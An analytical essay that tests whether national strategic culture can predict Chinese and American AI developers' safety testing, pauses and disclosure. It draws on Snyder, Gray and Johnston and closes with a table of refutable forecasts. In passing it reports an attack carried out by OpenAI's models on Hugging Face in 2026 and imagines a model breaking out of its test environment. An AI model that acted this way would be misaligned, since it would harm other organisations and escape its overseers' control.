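# Predicting foreign AI developers' safety and disclosure practices from national strategic culture

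## What strategic culture means and how it can be tested

In the study of international security, strategic culture means the beliefs, habits and preferences about security that a national community of decision-makers supposedly shares and passes on. American analysts introduced the concept in the 1970s while trying to predict how Soviet leaders would behave in a nuclear war. Governments and commentators now reason in much the same way about artificial intelligence when they use what they take to be a rival country's outlook on security to predict how its AI developers will handle dangerous systems. Most of this literature consists of American inferences about China, but Chinese inferences about the United States have the same form and need the same checks.

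If developers in one country slow down, test more, or publish a danger they have found in their own models, will developers in a rival country do the same? The 2026 calls for slower development depend a good deal on the answer. Analysts who use strategic culture predict it from what decision-makers in the rival country believe, and they may be correct. But incentives, institutions and a developer's technical position can produce the same conduct, so an analyst who wants to credit culture has to show what it explains that these other factors don't.

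### Three acts and four actors

The question covers three acts. *Testing* means evaluating an AI system for dangerous capabilities or failures, before or after its release. A *pause* is a deliberate halt or slowdown of training, deployment or release for safety reasons. A delay caused by a chip shortage is not a pause, though the two can look alike from outside. *Disclosure* means telling a regulator, an affected party, another government or the public about test results, risks or incidents.

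A developer can do one of these things without doing the others. It can test thoroughly and tell nobody, report an incident to its own regulator but not to foreign governments, or hold back a model without giving a reason. The prediction that a rival "will be less careful" therefore combines three predictions, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others. The most common mistake is to draw conclusions about testing from disclosure. An analyst who finds no published test results has learned something about what the developer publishes, but not whether it ran the tests.

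A forecast also needs to specify the actor. A country's political leadership sets priorities, its regulators write and enforce rules, its companies train and release most of the models, and its military buys or builds systems for its own use. A sentence that begins "China will" or "America will" doesn't specify which of them will act. Forecasts about frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, often concern details that a leader's speech about safety does not settle, such as how many days a company gives its test team before a launch. These actors are easiest to conflate in China's party-state, the system in which the Communist Party directs the state, because direction from the top makes it natural to assume that everyone below thinks alike.

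### Snyder's prediction about the Soviet Union

Snyder (1977) introduced the term "strategic culture" in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a report for RAND, the American research organisation. He defined it as all the ideas, trained emotional reactions and habits of conduct concerning nuclear strategy that members of a national strategic community have learned from instruction or by copying one another. The definition covers a community of strategists, not a whole people, and applies only to nuclear strategy. It would take separate evidence to show that habits officers acquire in planning nuclear war also govern how engineers test software.

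The report challenged a common assumption among Western analysts at the time that Soviet leaders understood deterrence as Americans did. Americans reasoned that each side had cause to hold back because each could destroy the other whatever happened. American strategists had built doctrines of limited nuclear war on this reasoning. They thought that even in a war the two sides might restrict themselves to certain targets and weapons, because each would deter the other from going further. Snyder traced a distinctively Soviet approach to historical, institutional and political causes, and argued that the American doctrines conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. He concluded that Soviet decision-makers might not observe American ideas of mutual restraint once war had begun.

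A proposal for a mutual AI pause poses a similar problem, because the side that designs the rule of restraint has to guess whether the other side accepts the idea behind it.

Snyder attached three caveats to his conclusion. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Even deeply rooted beliefs could change, if slowly, in response to technical or other changes in the environment. And doctrine was only one possible influence on Soviet leaders in a crisis, since the temptations and constraints of the situation might also affect what they did. Unfortunately, people who borrow the concept often omit these caveats, even though the last one implies that an analyst can describe a culture correctly and still get the behaviour wrong.

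Twelve years later, *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War* (Warner, 1989) reviewed the Soviet record from 1954 onwards, Western assessments of it, and the evidence behind those assessments. Warner found that Soviet doctrinal writing did show an interest in limiting nuclear use, for military and political reasons. The Soviets still rejected the idea that anyone could fight a nuclear war in a *highly* limited manner, and their operational doctrine strongly favoured pre-emption, above all in Europe. But their strike forces and tight central control over the first release of nuclear weapons would have allowed them to fight under a wide range of self-imposed constraints.

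Warner's finding therefore gives Snyder partial support on doctrine. It also shows that the Soviets had the means to show restraint, whatever their doctrine, which a study of beliefs alone would have missed. No limited nuclear war ever occurred to reveal whether they would have followed their doctrine or used those means. Forecasts about AI developers face the same gap between what a developer can do, what its doctrine favours and what it does on the day. A company may have the staff and tools to run a dangerous-capability test and a stated policy of running it, but skip it because a competitor is about to launch.

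### Gray and Johnston on whether culture includes behaviour

Snyder's definition counted habits of conduct as part of culture, a choice that later divided the field. The strategist Colin Gray, its most stubborn defender, argued for this first-generation view in *Strategic culture as context* (1999). He defines culture as the persisting ideas, attitudes, traditions, habits of mind and preferred methods of operation that a security community passes on and that its history has made more or less specific to it. In his view, culture both surrounds behaviour and forms part of it, so no strategic act is free of it. Germans "cannot help but be Germans", whether or not they are fighting the war they would have chosen.

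His main opponent was Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who works on China. Johnston objected that the early writers had counted technology, geography, ideology and past conduct all as culture. Several of these could explain a strategic choice by themselves, and could even imply opposite choices. If they all count as culture, no non-cultural explanation is left to compare culture with. And if the conduct itself is part of the culture, no conduct could ever refute the theory.

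Gray replied that Johnston was wrong to seek a falsifiable theory, and compared the search to the error of a doctor who treats body and mind as entirely separable. He wrote that definitions are neither right nor wrong, but that one a scholar has shaped to suit theory-building is unusually likely to mislead. He also rejected the objection that an all-pervading culture explains everything and therefore nothing, arguing that strategy has many other dimensions, including geography, technology, command and chance.

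Gray applied his version of the concept to Britain in the First World War. Britain had, in his view, an overwhelmingly maritime strategic culture, but in 1914–18 it fought a land war on the continent with a mass army. Gray did not count this against the theory. He argued that culture explains why the continental role felt so foreign to the British, not why Britain took it on. That is a plausible reading of British memory, but it does not help with forecasting. Someone who had predicted in 1913, on grounds of culture, that Britain would stay off the continent would have been badly wrong, and the error would not have counted as evidence against Gray's theory.

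Gray, the best-known defender of the broad definition, partly accepted this criticism. He admitted that some of his early work may have looked "perilously tautological". He also held that policymakers should use the concept to interpret observed behaviour, and that it was poorly suited to prediction because many factors can trigger behaviour. AI analysts now use it for prediction.

Johnston and Gray disagreed less than their tone suggests. In his reply, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston said they agreed on a great deal, including that strategic cultures are critical to explaining how groups think and act over the use of force, and that these cultures are more than a by-product of the distribution of power. In a 2006 paper, republished in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026), Gray wrote that whether to include behaviour in the definition was a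 burning issue for theory-builders but otherwise of no great significance. The broad definition survives in applied work such as *Strategic Culture* (Kuznar, 2023), a report on the concept's use in deterrence that lists "patterned behaviors" among the components.

This issue matters more for a forecaster than Gray allowed. An analyst might claim that a country's developers disclose little because their culture prizes secrecy. If the evidence for the secretive culture is that developers there disclose little, the claim is circular. The analyst can also make it fit any unexpected result. When a developer does publish a report of a serious incident, the analyst can describe the way it was published as characteristically guarded. The evidence for the culture therefore has to come from something other than the conduct being predicted.

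Gray supplied the one good defense of the first generation in a footnote. Michael Desch, a critic, thought the Cold War theories were largely discredited but credited them with making clear predictions that scholars could check against events and other theories. Snyder's warning was one such prediction, because it specified who might act and what they might do. An analyst can make a testable claim with a loose definition, but the looseness makes it easy to explain the result away.

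### How Johnston tested Chinese strategic culture

Johnston tried to do better in *Cultural Realism* (1995), a study of premodern Chinese strategy. He asked whether China had a consistent and lasting strategic culture and, if so, how far it had influenced policy. China was a demanding case because many scholars held that Confucian teaching, which condemned offensive war and ranked civil above military virtue, had made the country distinctively defensive. They pointed to the wall-building of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) as the symbol of this defensiveness.

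By the 1990s Johnston was using a narrower idea of culture than Snyder or Gray. He later summarised it, in the slides *Caveat Emptor* (2023), as taken-for-granted concepts about the role and efficacy of military force, which yield a ranking of strategic options that seems uniquely realistic to those who hold it. The idea centres on people's beliefs about how frequent conflict is in human affairs, how far disputes are zero-sum (one side gains only what the other loses), and how well violence works. A hyper-militarist would answer "high" on all three and a hyper-pacifist "low". Because these are beliefs, an analyst can look for them in texts before examining behaviour.

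The procedure ran in this order.

1. *Choose the texts.* Johnston took the Seven Military Classics, a collection that includes Sun Zi's *Art of War*. Editors compiled it in 1083, and it then formed the basis of the examinations for military office. That matters, because it gives a reason to think that later officials had absorbed the contents.
2. *Extract ranked preferences.* He used cognitive mapping, which charts the claims about cause and effect in a text, and symbolic analysis, which examines its stock idioms and images. The aim was to find which strategy each text ranks above which, for instance attack over static defence and defence over accommodation.
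3. *Check consistency.* If the texts had produced conflicting rankings, he could not have spoken of a single Chinese strategic culture, and the inquiry would have stopped there.
4. *Compare with decisions.* He applied similar techniques to memorials, the written submissions in which Ming officials argued over policy towards the Mongols, to see whether these decision-makers held the same ranking. Then he assessed how far their preferences shaped what the dynasty did.

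The theory could have failed at the third step or at the fourth, which the broad definition does not allow.

It passed, with a result that few specialists had expected. Joseph Esherick summarised the findings in his review of the book for the *Journal of Asian Studies*. The classics share what Johnston called a "parabellum" outlook, from the Latin saying about preparing for war, which includes a preference for offensive and pre-emptive force. Ming policy tended the same way. Officials used Confucian language about winning without fighting to make policy look legitimate, but it did not guide policy. Johnston attributed their calls for restraint to military weakness at the time. An analyst who had forecast Ming conduct from the professed doctrine would have been wrong, despite having many quotations to support the forecast.

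Esherick admired Johnston's rigour but doubted his coding. Johnston's "offensive" category included "active defense", which a footnote defined as attacking Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory. Most people would call that defence. Esherick also thought Johnston too quick to attribute restraint to weakness, since a political preference for peace might have kept the armies weak. Both objections concern how to classify conduct, and the same problem arises with AI developers. If a company postpones a launch by three weeks and cites "further evaluation", someone has to decide whether that was a pause. That decision can determine the result, so it is better to write the rule down before looking at the cases.

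The choice of texts also leaves room for dispute. *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026) draws on the same classics and, like Johnston, rejects the idea that China is uniquely peaceful. It derives a more specific pattern, in which China strikes first, by surprise and with overwhelming force, and withdraws once the enemy has learned a lesson. Neither reading gives a ranking of safety tests. An analyst needs several more steps to get from border war to a software company's release policy, and each one weakens the inference.

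Johnston concluded that there may be fewer differences in strategic culture between countries than enthusiasts for the concept suppose. The hard-line outlook he found in the Ming archive resembles the realpolitik of many other states. Analysts of a rival usually want to predict how its conduct will differ, but if he is right, culture can influence Chinese conduct without giving any reason to expect it to differ from American conduct.

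### Why a real culture may not show in conduct

Johnston listed several reasons why a culture might fail to explain what happens, even if the analyst has identified it correctly. Organisations' standard procedures, leaders' personalities, domestic opposition and pressure from adversaries can also shape decisions. A culture can also change through contact with others or when a new group gains power. NSI, the research firm that published his slides, concluded in its summary of the talk that cultural evidence can indicate whether a government is more militaristic but does not always predict a particular decision.

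A country can have several competing strategic cultures. Johnston distinguished three in China. The first is hyper-militaristic, with roots in Maoism, Leninism and ethno-national stereotypes. The second is a more ordinary realpolitik, which recognises some shared interests and uses both force and institutions to defend sovereignty. The third is liberal-internationalist, and holds that development benefits all sides and that multilateral bodies can keep conflict in check. An official of the third school might see a shared channel for reporting AI incidents as ordinary prudence, while one of the first might see it as a leak. Johnston therefore advised analysts to say that certain decision-makers hold a certain type of strategic culture at a certain time, rather than that "Chinese strategic culture is X".

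Gray accepted this plurality and extended it to groups within a nation. He noted that an American naval officer may be an aviator, a submariner or an intelligence specialist, and that each profession has its own cultural influence. Machine-learning engineers, safety regulators and missile officers probably differ from one another at least as much as these naval officers do.

The Ming officials' Confucian phrases raise a separate problem, which Bradley Klein had described in general terms some years before Johnston's book. Klein's "Hegemony and Strategic Culture" (1988) distinguished declared strategic culture from actual strategic culture. Elites use the declared version to justify their security policy and keep alternatives out of public debate, so it can sound sincere and stay consistent for decades yet predict their behavior poorly. Critics complained that this approach was better at unmasking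 official language than at explaining policy, but the warning applies to nearly every kind of evidence about AI. A minister's speech on responsible development is a declaration. A company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached, is also a declaration until someone compares it with the company's record.

How long an accurate description of a strategic culture stays accurate depends on which part of the culture it describes. Gray thought that anything that could be reshaped within a decade hardly deserved to be called culture. Kerry Longhurst, in *Germany and the Use of Force* (2004), separated three layers that change at different speeds. Foundational elements, the deep beliefs about what force is for, change slowest. Regulatory practices, such as doctrines and institutional structures, change faster. Security practices,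 the day-to-day operational decisions, change fastest. A shock can alter daily practices quickly, but it changes the foundational beliefs only if the experience goes deep enough to undermine them.

After more than seven decades of neutrality, Finland joined NATO in 2023. Public support for joining had risen from roughly 25 per cent to over 75 per cent within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Scholars have offered this as an example of a shock changing a strategic culture's core beliefs, although public polling is not direct evidence of what strategists believed. Whether or not those beliefs changed, a forecast made in 2021 from Finland's history of neutrality would have wrongly predicted that it would stay out.

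In Longhurst's terms, a developer's testing routine belongs mostly to the fast layer, and a rule requiring it to report incidents belongs to the middle one. The evidence for cultural arguments usually comes from the slow layer, which includes the classics, founding myths and formative wars. Anyone who bases a forecast for next year on that evidence alone has to assume that the two faster layers will not change.

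### What a prediction has to specify

A usable prediction needs a named actor, a named act, a date, and an observation that would count against it. No event could refute the claim that China will not slow down for safety, because "China" and "slow down" can be reinterpreted to fit whatever happens. A testable version would be that a named company will not, before 31 December 2027, postpone the release of a flagship model by thirty days or more while publicly giving a safety reason. One five-week delay publicly attributed to safety would refute it.

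The wording of a prediction also determines what a result can prove. If the prediction is that a company will not both pause a launch and disclose its reasons, a company that delays a launch without explaining why does not refute it. Testing for pauses alone requires a different prediction and a way to observe pauses that companies don't explain. The claim that American "hegemonism" will keep the United States racing, a stereotype that Johnston reports from the Chinese side, should likewise specify which American company or agency will refuse which restraint, and by when.

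A prediction based on strategic culture may come true for reasons unrelated to culture. Johnston wrote that it is bad analysis to assume that a factor explains an outcome without testing it against other factors. The main alternative is a structural explanation, which attributes conduct to incentives, institutions, resources or competitive position. A company that trails the leaders and is short of money has reason to release its model on schedule in any country. If both explanations predict that release, it is not evidence for one over the other. The analyst has to look for a case where they disagree, such as a developer with strong commercial reasons to disclose a flaw and a supposed cultural reason to hide it, and write down beforehand what each explanation predicts.

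## Setting out the cultural arguments about Chinese and American developers

Writers who predict how Chinese companies will handle dangerous AI often combine several reasons and present them as a single national habit. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley (2023) point to a blithe attitude to technological risk, a recklessly ambitious government and its mismanagement of crises. The attitude is cultural, the ambition gives officials and companies an incentive to hurry, and the mismanagement is a record of past conduct, which they attribute to authoritarian rule. A reader who doubts the cultural claim can't tell how much of the prediction depends on it.

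Rewriting the claim as numbered premises makes that visible. The analyst starts from the conclusion, phrased as something a particular actor will do, and lists what would have to be true for it to follow. The list has to include the step that authors most often leave out, which links a government or a public to the companies that train the models. Each premise then gets one of four labels:

- *Culture*: a belief or preference that the decision-makers share.
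- *Regime type*: an effect of political institutions, such as censorship or one-party rule.
- *Incentive*: what an actor gains or loses, given its position in the market, its resources and its rivals.
- *Track record*: past conduct. This is evidence, and it still needs one of the other labels to explain it.

When a premise seems to fit two labels, the analyst can imagine the same people working under different institutions. For example, if officials would stop hiding bad news once a free press could expose them, the premise that they hide it belongs under regime type. The analyst can then remove the cultural premises and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument is structural, even if its author calls it cultural.

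### China will be careless and secretive

Drexel and Kelley wrote their article at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. The Party suppresses news of accidents, so the public cannot demand safer practice and officials need not learn from failure. *(Regime type)*
2. Officials who report bad news endanger their careers, so warnings reach the top late. *(Regime type)*
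3. Government drives to speed up development have ended in disaster before. *(Track record)*
4. A challenger takes more risks than the leader it is trying to catch. *(Incentive)*
5. The Chinese public and technology industry think that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks. *(Culture)*
6. Companies that train AI models will behave as officials and industries did in the earlier cases. *(Track record, carried over to a new field)*

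It follows that leading Chinese developers will test less than American ones, will not pause, and will hide their failures.

The best evidence concerns late warnings. Drexel and Kelley recount that the Chinese government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat. The problem recurred even though the government had the money and a strong motive to fix it. Officials did not admit that people could infect one another with COVID until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in December 2019. As examples of the forced campaigns, Drexel and Kelley cite the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to collectivise farms and multiply steel output, in which an estimated 30 million people starved. They also cite the rush into commercial satellite launches that preceded a fatal rocket crash on a Chinese town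 in 1996.

The cultural premise is much weaker. It comes from a 2022 Ipsos poll in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents, but only 35 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The poll measured the views of the public, who don't decide when to release a model, and the Chinese public has since become less optimistic. Matt Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, reports that fear of losing work to AI has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people and, as far as he can tell, among senior officials. This counts against a picture of boundless faith in technology, although the fear is about jobs rather than catastrophic accidents.

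Drexel and Kelley's argument doesn't depend much on the poll. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* (2023), Kelley said that the causes of China's optimism make it more dangerous, though the optimism alone does not necessarily do so. She thought that the United States had once been just as hopeful about technology and had grown wary through hard lessons, which censorship keeps out of the Chinese media. On that account, attitudes follow from institutions and would change if the Chinese media reported those lessons. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Caleb Withers give three main reasons, none of them a belief, for an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes from China: the push to accelerate development, the record of authoritarian crisis mismanagement, and the censorship of information about accidents.

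The premise about challengers isn't specific to China either. It would apply to an American company in third place, and would no longer apply to a Chinese company that took the lead.

Drexel and Kelley anticipated two objections. The first is that China regulates AI, and they answered that much of the legislation serves to keep companies obedient and competitive. The second is that China trails in AI and so lacks the most dangerous systems, and they answered that developers can copy advanced models and strip out the safety features. Neither answer supports the sixth premise, which assumes that an AI company resembles a provincial health office or a rocket programme. Ding and Li dispute that premise, citing China's record in other hazardous industries.

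The argument can also become impossible to disprove. In 2023 the authors acknowledged that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis, but if censorship hides accidents, an analyst can read continued silence as proof of concealment, and no year without reported accidents would count in China's favour. CNAS (2025), announcing a later report by Drexel, contrasted China's "disaster-prone approach" with America's "cautious approach". The best-known AI accident since then is American, the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This makes the contrast hard to take for granted, though it doesn't show that Chinese developers are safer, since outsiders can count only the accidents they hear about.

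The argument has also had effects in Washington. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes Drexel and Kelley's article as one of the works that use a supposed race with China to justify dropping established American safety thresholds. The article itself, however, urged American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work.

### Chinese safety rules serve political control

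A second group of writers accepts that China tests AI systems extensively and disputes what the tests are for. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, another CNAS report, argues that the risks of Chinese AI "flow from the nature of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Alex Colville made a similar case in 2025 for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language. Put together, their argument is:

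1. The Party tolerates no independent centre of power and treats AI as a means of control. *(Regime type)*
2. The law lets it compel companies to cooperate, and none has the political space to refuse. *(Regime type)*
3. The tests it has made compulsory put political content first. *(Track record)*
4. Companies concentrate on the tests they must pass in order to launch. *(Incentive)*
5. This leaves them less time and staff to test for dangerous capabilities. *(Incentive)*

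Chinese developers will therefore test a great deal, mostly for the wrong dangers, and will disclose the results to the regulator but not to the public.

The third premise has good support. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, keeps a registry of public-facing AI products. According to Remler, developers must supply documentation and pass a security assessment before deployment, under rules that require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values". China Media Project describes a standard, published in March 2025, that requires developers to maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions cover 31 risks, with violations of socialist values listed first. A sample question set, partly written by a body that helped to draft the standard, tests whether a model identifies advocacy of human rights as a possible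 threat to state power.

Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave official reassurances but named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and praised government initiatives. The answers show that political limits affect the finished product, but they aren't evidence that anyone neglected another kind of test.

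The argument has a gap because neither writer measures how much effort companies put into political tests, or what they would have done with that effort otherwise. Colville acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that companies have their own internal benchmarks. A team that learns to run thousands of test questions every month might even get better at testing for other things. The conclusion about dangerous capabilities needs direct evidence from the developers' own test results, which the registry can't provide.

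Remler's appeal to the nature of the Party has a different weakness. He says that nature has been stable for decades, so it can't explain why the Party's AI policy has tightened and loosened several times since 2017. It may still limit those changes, and Remler could more easily defend the narrower claim that no Chinese rule will ever let a developer escape the Party's supervision.

### A leadership that prizes control will regulate dangerous AI

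A regulator that can block a chatbot for its answers about Taiwan could also block one that helps to design a virus. It would need leaders who regarded the second as a threat. Several Carnegie Endowment papers contain evidence that such leaders exist, or soon may, and the argument one can build from them is:

1. Party leaders will not tolerate a technology that escapes their control or endangers public order. *(Regime type)*
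2. Scientists whom they trust have come to believe that advanced AI could do both, and some leaders now repeat the warning. *(Culture)*
3. The Party has imposed heavy costs on technology companies before. *(Track record)*
4. It does this when it feels technologically and economically strong, and holds back when it feels weak. *(Incentive)*
5. It will treat frontier AI as a threat of this kind before an accident forces it to. *(Culture)*

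The state will then require tests for dangerous capabilities and order a pause if a model fails. Companies will report to the state, which will decide what to release to the public.

Sheehan (2024) traces the change in beliefs in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. In 2021 Wen Gao, a computer scientist who had once led a study session for the Politburo, co-authored a paper on machines that improve themselves beyond human control. That September, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the phrase in October 2023. The same month, Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Western colleagues in a paper that warned of mass deaths and even human extinction. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting where Party leaders set policy for years ahead, called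 for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

The Plenum's use of "safety" is ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and officials often use it for political security. Sheehan infers from the clause's position that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. The clause follows food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety, while AI-generated content comes up in a separate section. The follow-up documents differed in focus. An official explainer discussed employment and privacy, whereas an article in the *People's Daily* called for research on controlling large general-purpose models.

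Colville disputes this reading and calls the convergence with Western concerns imagined. He notes that ten of the seventeen companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standard with the 2,000 political questions. Sheehan relies mainly on declarations by leaders and scientists, and Colville on the tests companies must pass. The binding standard is better evidence for forecasting next year's tests, though the declarations give some indication of which risks the next standard might add.

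Sheehan also named the creation of a body like the British and American AI safety institutes as a sign to watch for. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in early 2025, only partly fits. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but it isn't an agency that governs AI.

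The fourth premise comes from *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), which divides the years since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 the government invested heavily and regulated little. Then the economy recovered strongly, and the government, believing that China had caught up, cracked down. It suspended the financial company Ant Group's share sale and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, just as growth slumped. In April 2023 the regulator proposed making developers guarantee that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules of July 2023 were softer.

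Since the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, confidence has been high and the economy weak. Singer and Sheehan say that the two have moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, and that this makes Beijing harder than ever to predict. Their pattern supports a forecast of more control if the economy recovers, but it rests on very few turns of the cycle. The control that returned in the crackdown was also mostly ideological. An analyst who expects the next crackdown to bring frontier safety rules has to add the fifth premise, which has the least evidence.

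The second premise is cultural only in Johnston's narrower sense. Elite beliefs about AI changed this much within four years, which is too fast for culture in Gray's sense.

### China has different worries

Chan (2026), in an essay for the *New York Times*, thinks that American AI safety experts too often assume that China shares their fears. His argument has four main steps:

1. Chinese political leaders and company founders do not treat AI as a threat to humanity's existence. *(Culture)*
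2. Their developers have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they think that runaway self-improvement is a long way off. *(Incentive)*
3. They are trying to close the gap with American models. *(Incentive)*
4. Developers do not give up ground to avert a danger they consider remote. *(Incentive)*

Chinese developers will not pause development over the risk of runaway AI, but they will test for the risks their government does fear, such as deepfakes of leaders, psychological dependence on chatbots, and unrest.

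Chan attributes Chinese developers' calm about runaway AI mainly to scarce computing power. This is the most precise of the Chinese arguments because it links a belief to a cause that an analyst can observe. If chips became plentiful and Chinese developers still showed no alarm, the explanation would look weak. If they began to sound like American developers, the original difference would look structural.

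Chan's own description of Chinese models as nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's makes the belief in a distant takeoff harder to sustain. He also reports what he calls limited signs that attitudes are changing. Chinese officials have warned about cyberattacks since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, Xi mentioned "loss of control" in July, and a senior official of the internet regulator has since spoken of "extreme loss of control".

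Yao's warning of extinction doesn't refute the first premise, because Yao is an academic and Chan is writing about politicians and founders. The chief executive of Zhipu is a better counterexample because, according to Sheehan, he signed a joint statement in March 2024 on lines that frontier AI development should not cross.

### How the wish for control leads to opposite predictions

The Party's wish for control appears in some form in every argument so far except the bare version of Chan's, but the writers draw incompatible conclusions from it. If a Chinese developer finds that its model can break out of a test environment, leaders who see this as a threat to their rule will make every company test for it. If they see only an engineering fault, the regulator will keep checking models' answers about Taiwan instead. Leaders in both cases want control equally but disagree about whether escaped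 software endangers it.

The same premise can imply either secrecy or public disclosure. Officials who expect to take the blame have reason to hide the news, but if they can blame a company or a foreigner, publicity may strengthen their position. Drexel and Kelley describe cover-ups of epidemics, but also well-publicised scapegoating after the scandals over toxic toothpaste in 2007 and poisoned infant formula in 2008. In 2026, as Chan reports, Chinese officials quickly warned users that OpenClaw, a popular tool for automating computer tasks, could expose their data, and state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely.

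A central government that wants control demands filings and test results, but the same discipline gives local officials and company managers a reason to leave out the alarming parts. A confident Party may also discourage companies from acting alone. Singer and Sheehan think that Chinese developers, who had fairly wide latitude over frontier safety, may now hesitate to depart from norms they sense from above. This could make a voluntary pause less likely even where leaders worry about the risk.

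An analyst who starts from Chinese leaders' wish for control therefore needs at least two more premises, about which dangers the leaders see as threats to their rule and about who would be blamed for a failure. These premises determine the prediction, and they are easier to check than a general claim about Chinese political culture because an analyst can compare how state media treat failures by officials, private companies and foreigners.

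### The same argument about the United States

Gray made a comparable argument about his adopted country's rival and about the United States itself. Gray (1981), in *Nuclear Strategy and National Style*, a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, derives an American outlook from a history of ocean barriers, weak neighbours and victories. What critics call American impatience appears there as an expectation of short, cheap wars and a habit of preparing late. Applied to AI, the argument would run:

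1. Americans believe that they can achieve anything they attempt in earnest, with technology and managerial skill. *(Culture)*
2. They enter a conflict unprepared, suffer setbacks, mobilise and win, and expect to do so again. *(Culture, inferred from track record)*
3. They assume that other countries will come to share their ideas. *(Culture)*
4. Wealth and distance from enemies have allowed them to recover from mistakes. *(Incentive)*
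5. AI executives and engineers share the outlook that Gray found among soldiers and nuclear strategists. *(Culture)*

Someone who had reasoned this way in 2020 would have expected American developers to build quickly, test lightly and continue until something went wrong, then respond with a burst of spending and engineering work. They would also have expected Americans to assume that China would adopt American safety ideas. They could have inferred almost nothing from these premises about whether companies would publish their failures.

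Some of this looks right in hindsight. Chan's complaint that American experts project their own fears onto China is close to Gray's third point. The order of events in 2026 also fits, since the Hugging Face attack came in July and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a collective slowdown. But most organisations take more care after an accident, so American culture isn't needed to explain the sequence. Nor would technological optimism lead an analyst to expect leading executives to ask for slower progress, or barely a third of the public to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The American outlook that Gray described in 1981 and the cautious America of the CNAS reports would lead to different forecasts about the same companies.

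Gray's own account also describes a more restrained America. He wrote that the defence community of the 1960s and 1970s came to fear the arms race more than it feared the Soviet Union, and that it accepted the loss of nuclear superiority in the hope of reassuring Soviet leaders. An analyst who took those decades as typical would predict restraint and offers of mutual limits. Gray could not say whether this attitude reflected a long tradition or a subculture that was temporarily dominant. American strategic culture, like the Party's wish for control, can therefore support a forecast of either racing or restraint unless the analyst specifies which group is in charge.

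He acknowledged this sort of problem, warning that rival hypotheses might fit the same facts and that a determined theorist can usually find impressive support after the event. He also conceded to the scholar Ken Booth that many supposedly American traits in warfare occur elsewhere. An article in Military Strategy Magazine makes a related objection, that the American way of war is better described as "a pattern of adaptation" than as a fixed preference for force.

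Gray had one good reply to purely structural explanations. He argued that both superpowers had arms industries and competing bureaucracies but different policies, so someone must explain why similar institutions worked differently. The same challenge applies to AI, where companies in both countries compete for customers and investors. But the two countries also differ in their laws and access to chips, and anyone offering a cultural explanation has to rule out those differences as the cause. That includes Chinese analysts who attribute American AI policy to a national drive for dominance.

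### Predictions and what would refute them

None of the four Chinese arguments predicts that a company will soon pause voluntarily over runaway AI, so another year without such a pause would do very little to show which of them is right. A compulsory test for loss of control would help much more, because the regulation argument predicts it and the political-control argument does not.

Remler identifies seven leading Chinese developers, called "the seven" in the table: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Every prediction about Chinese developers has a deadline of 31 December 2027, while the American row covers past events. If a writer made no forecast about one of the three acts, the entry gives what the writer's premises imply.

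| Reading | Main premises | Testing | Pause | Disclosure | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless and secretive: Drexel and Kelley; Drexel and Withers | Censorship and fear for careers (regime type); catching up (incentive); past disasters (track record); optimism (culture) | Less than in the United States | None | Hidden until outsiders expose it | Two of the seven publish serious failures of their own models that no outsider had reported |
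| Rules serve political control: Remler; China Media Project | Intolerance of independent power (regime type); political standards (track record); tests required for launch (incentive) | Extensive for political content, thin for dangerous capabilities | Only over political content | To the regulator, not the public | The regulator makes a test for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risk a condition of release, and enforces it |
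| Control leads to regulation: Sheehan; Singer and Sheehan | Wish for control (regime type); changing elite beliefs (culture); past crackdowns (track record); confidence and growth (incentive) | State-required tests for dangerous capabilities | Ordered by the state | To the state, which decides what to publish | Growth recovers and Chinese models stay near the frontier, yet no such test becomes compulsory |
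| Different worries: Chan | No existential fear (culture); scarce computing power and catching up (incentive) | For social harms and, increasingly, cyberattacks | None over runaway AI | Official warnings about dangers the government already fears | One of the seven, still short of chips, delays a flagship model by thirty days or more and cites loss of control |
| American optimism and late preparation: Gray | Faith in technology, expectation of quick success (culture); room to recover from mistakes (incentive) | Light until an accident, then heavier | Only after a setback | No clear prediction | Leading American developers held back finished models on safety grounds before any serious accident |

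## Checking the prediction against nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries

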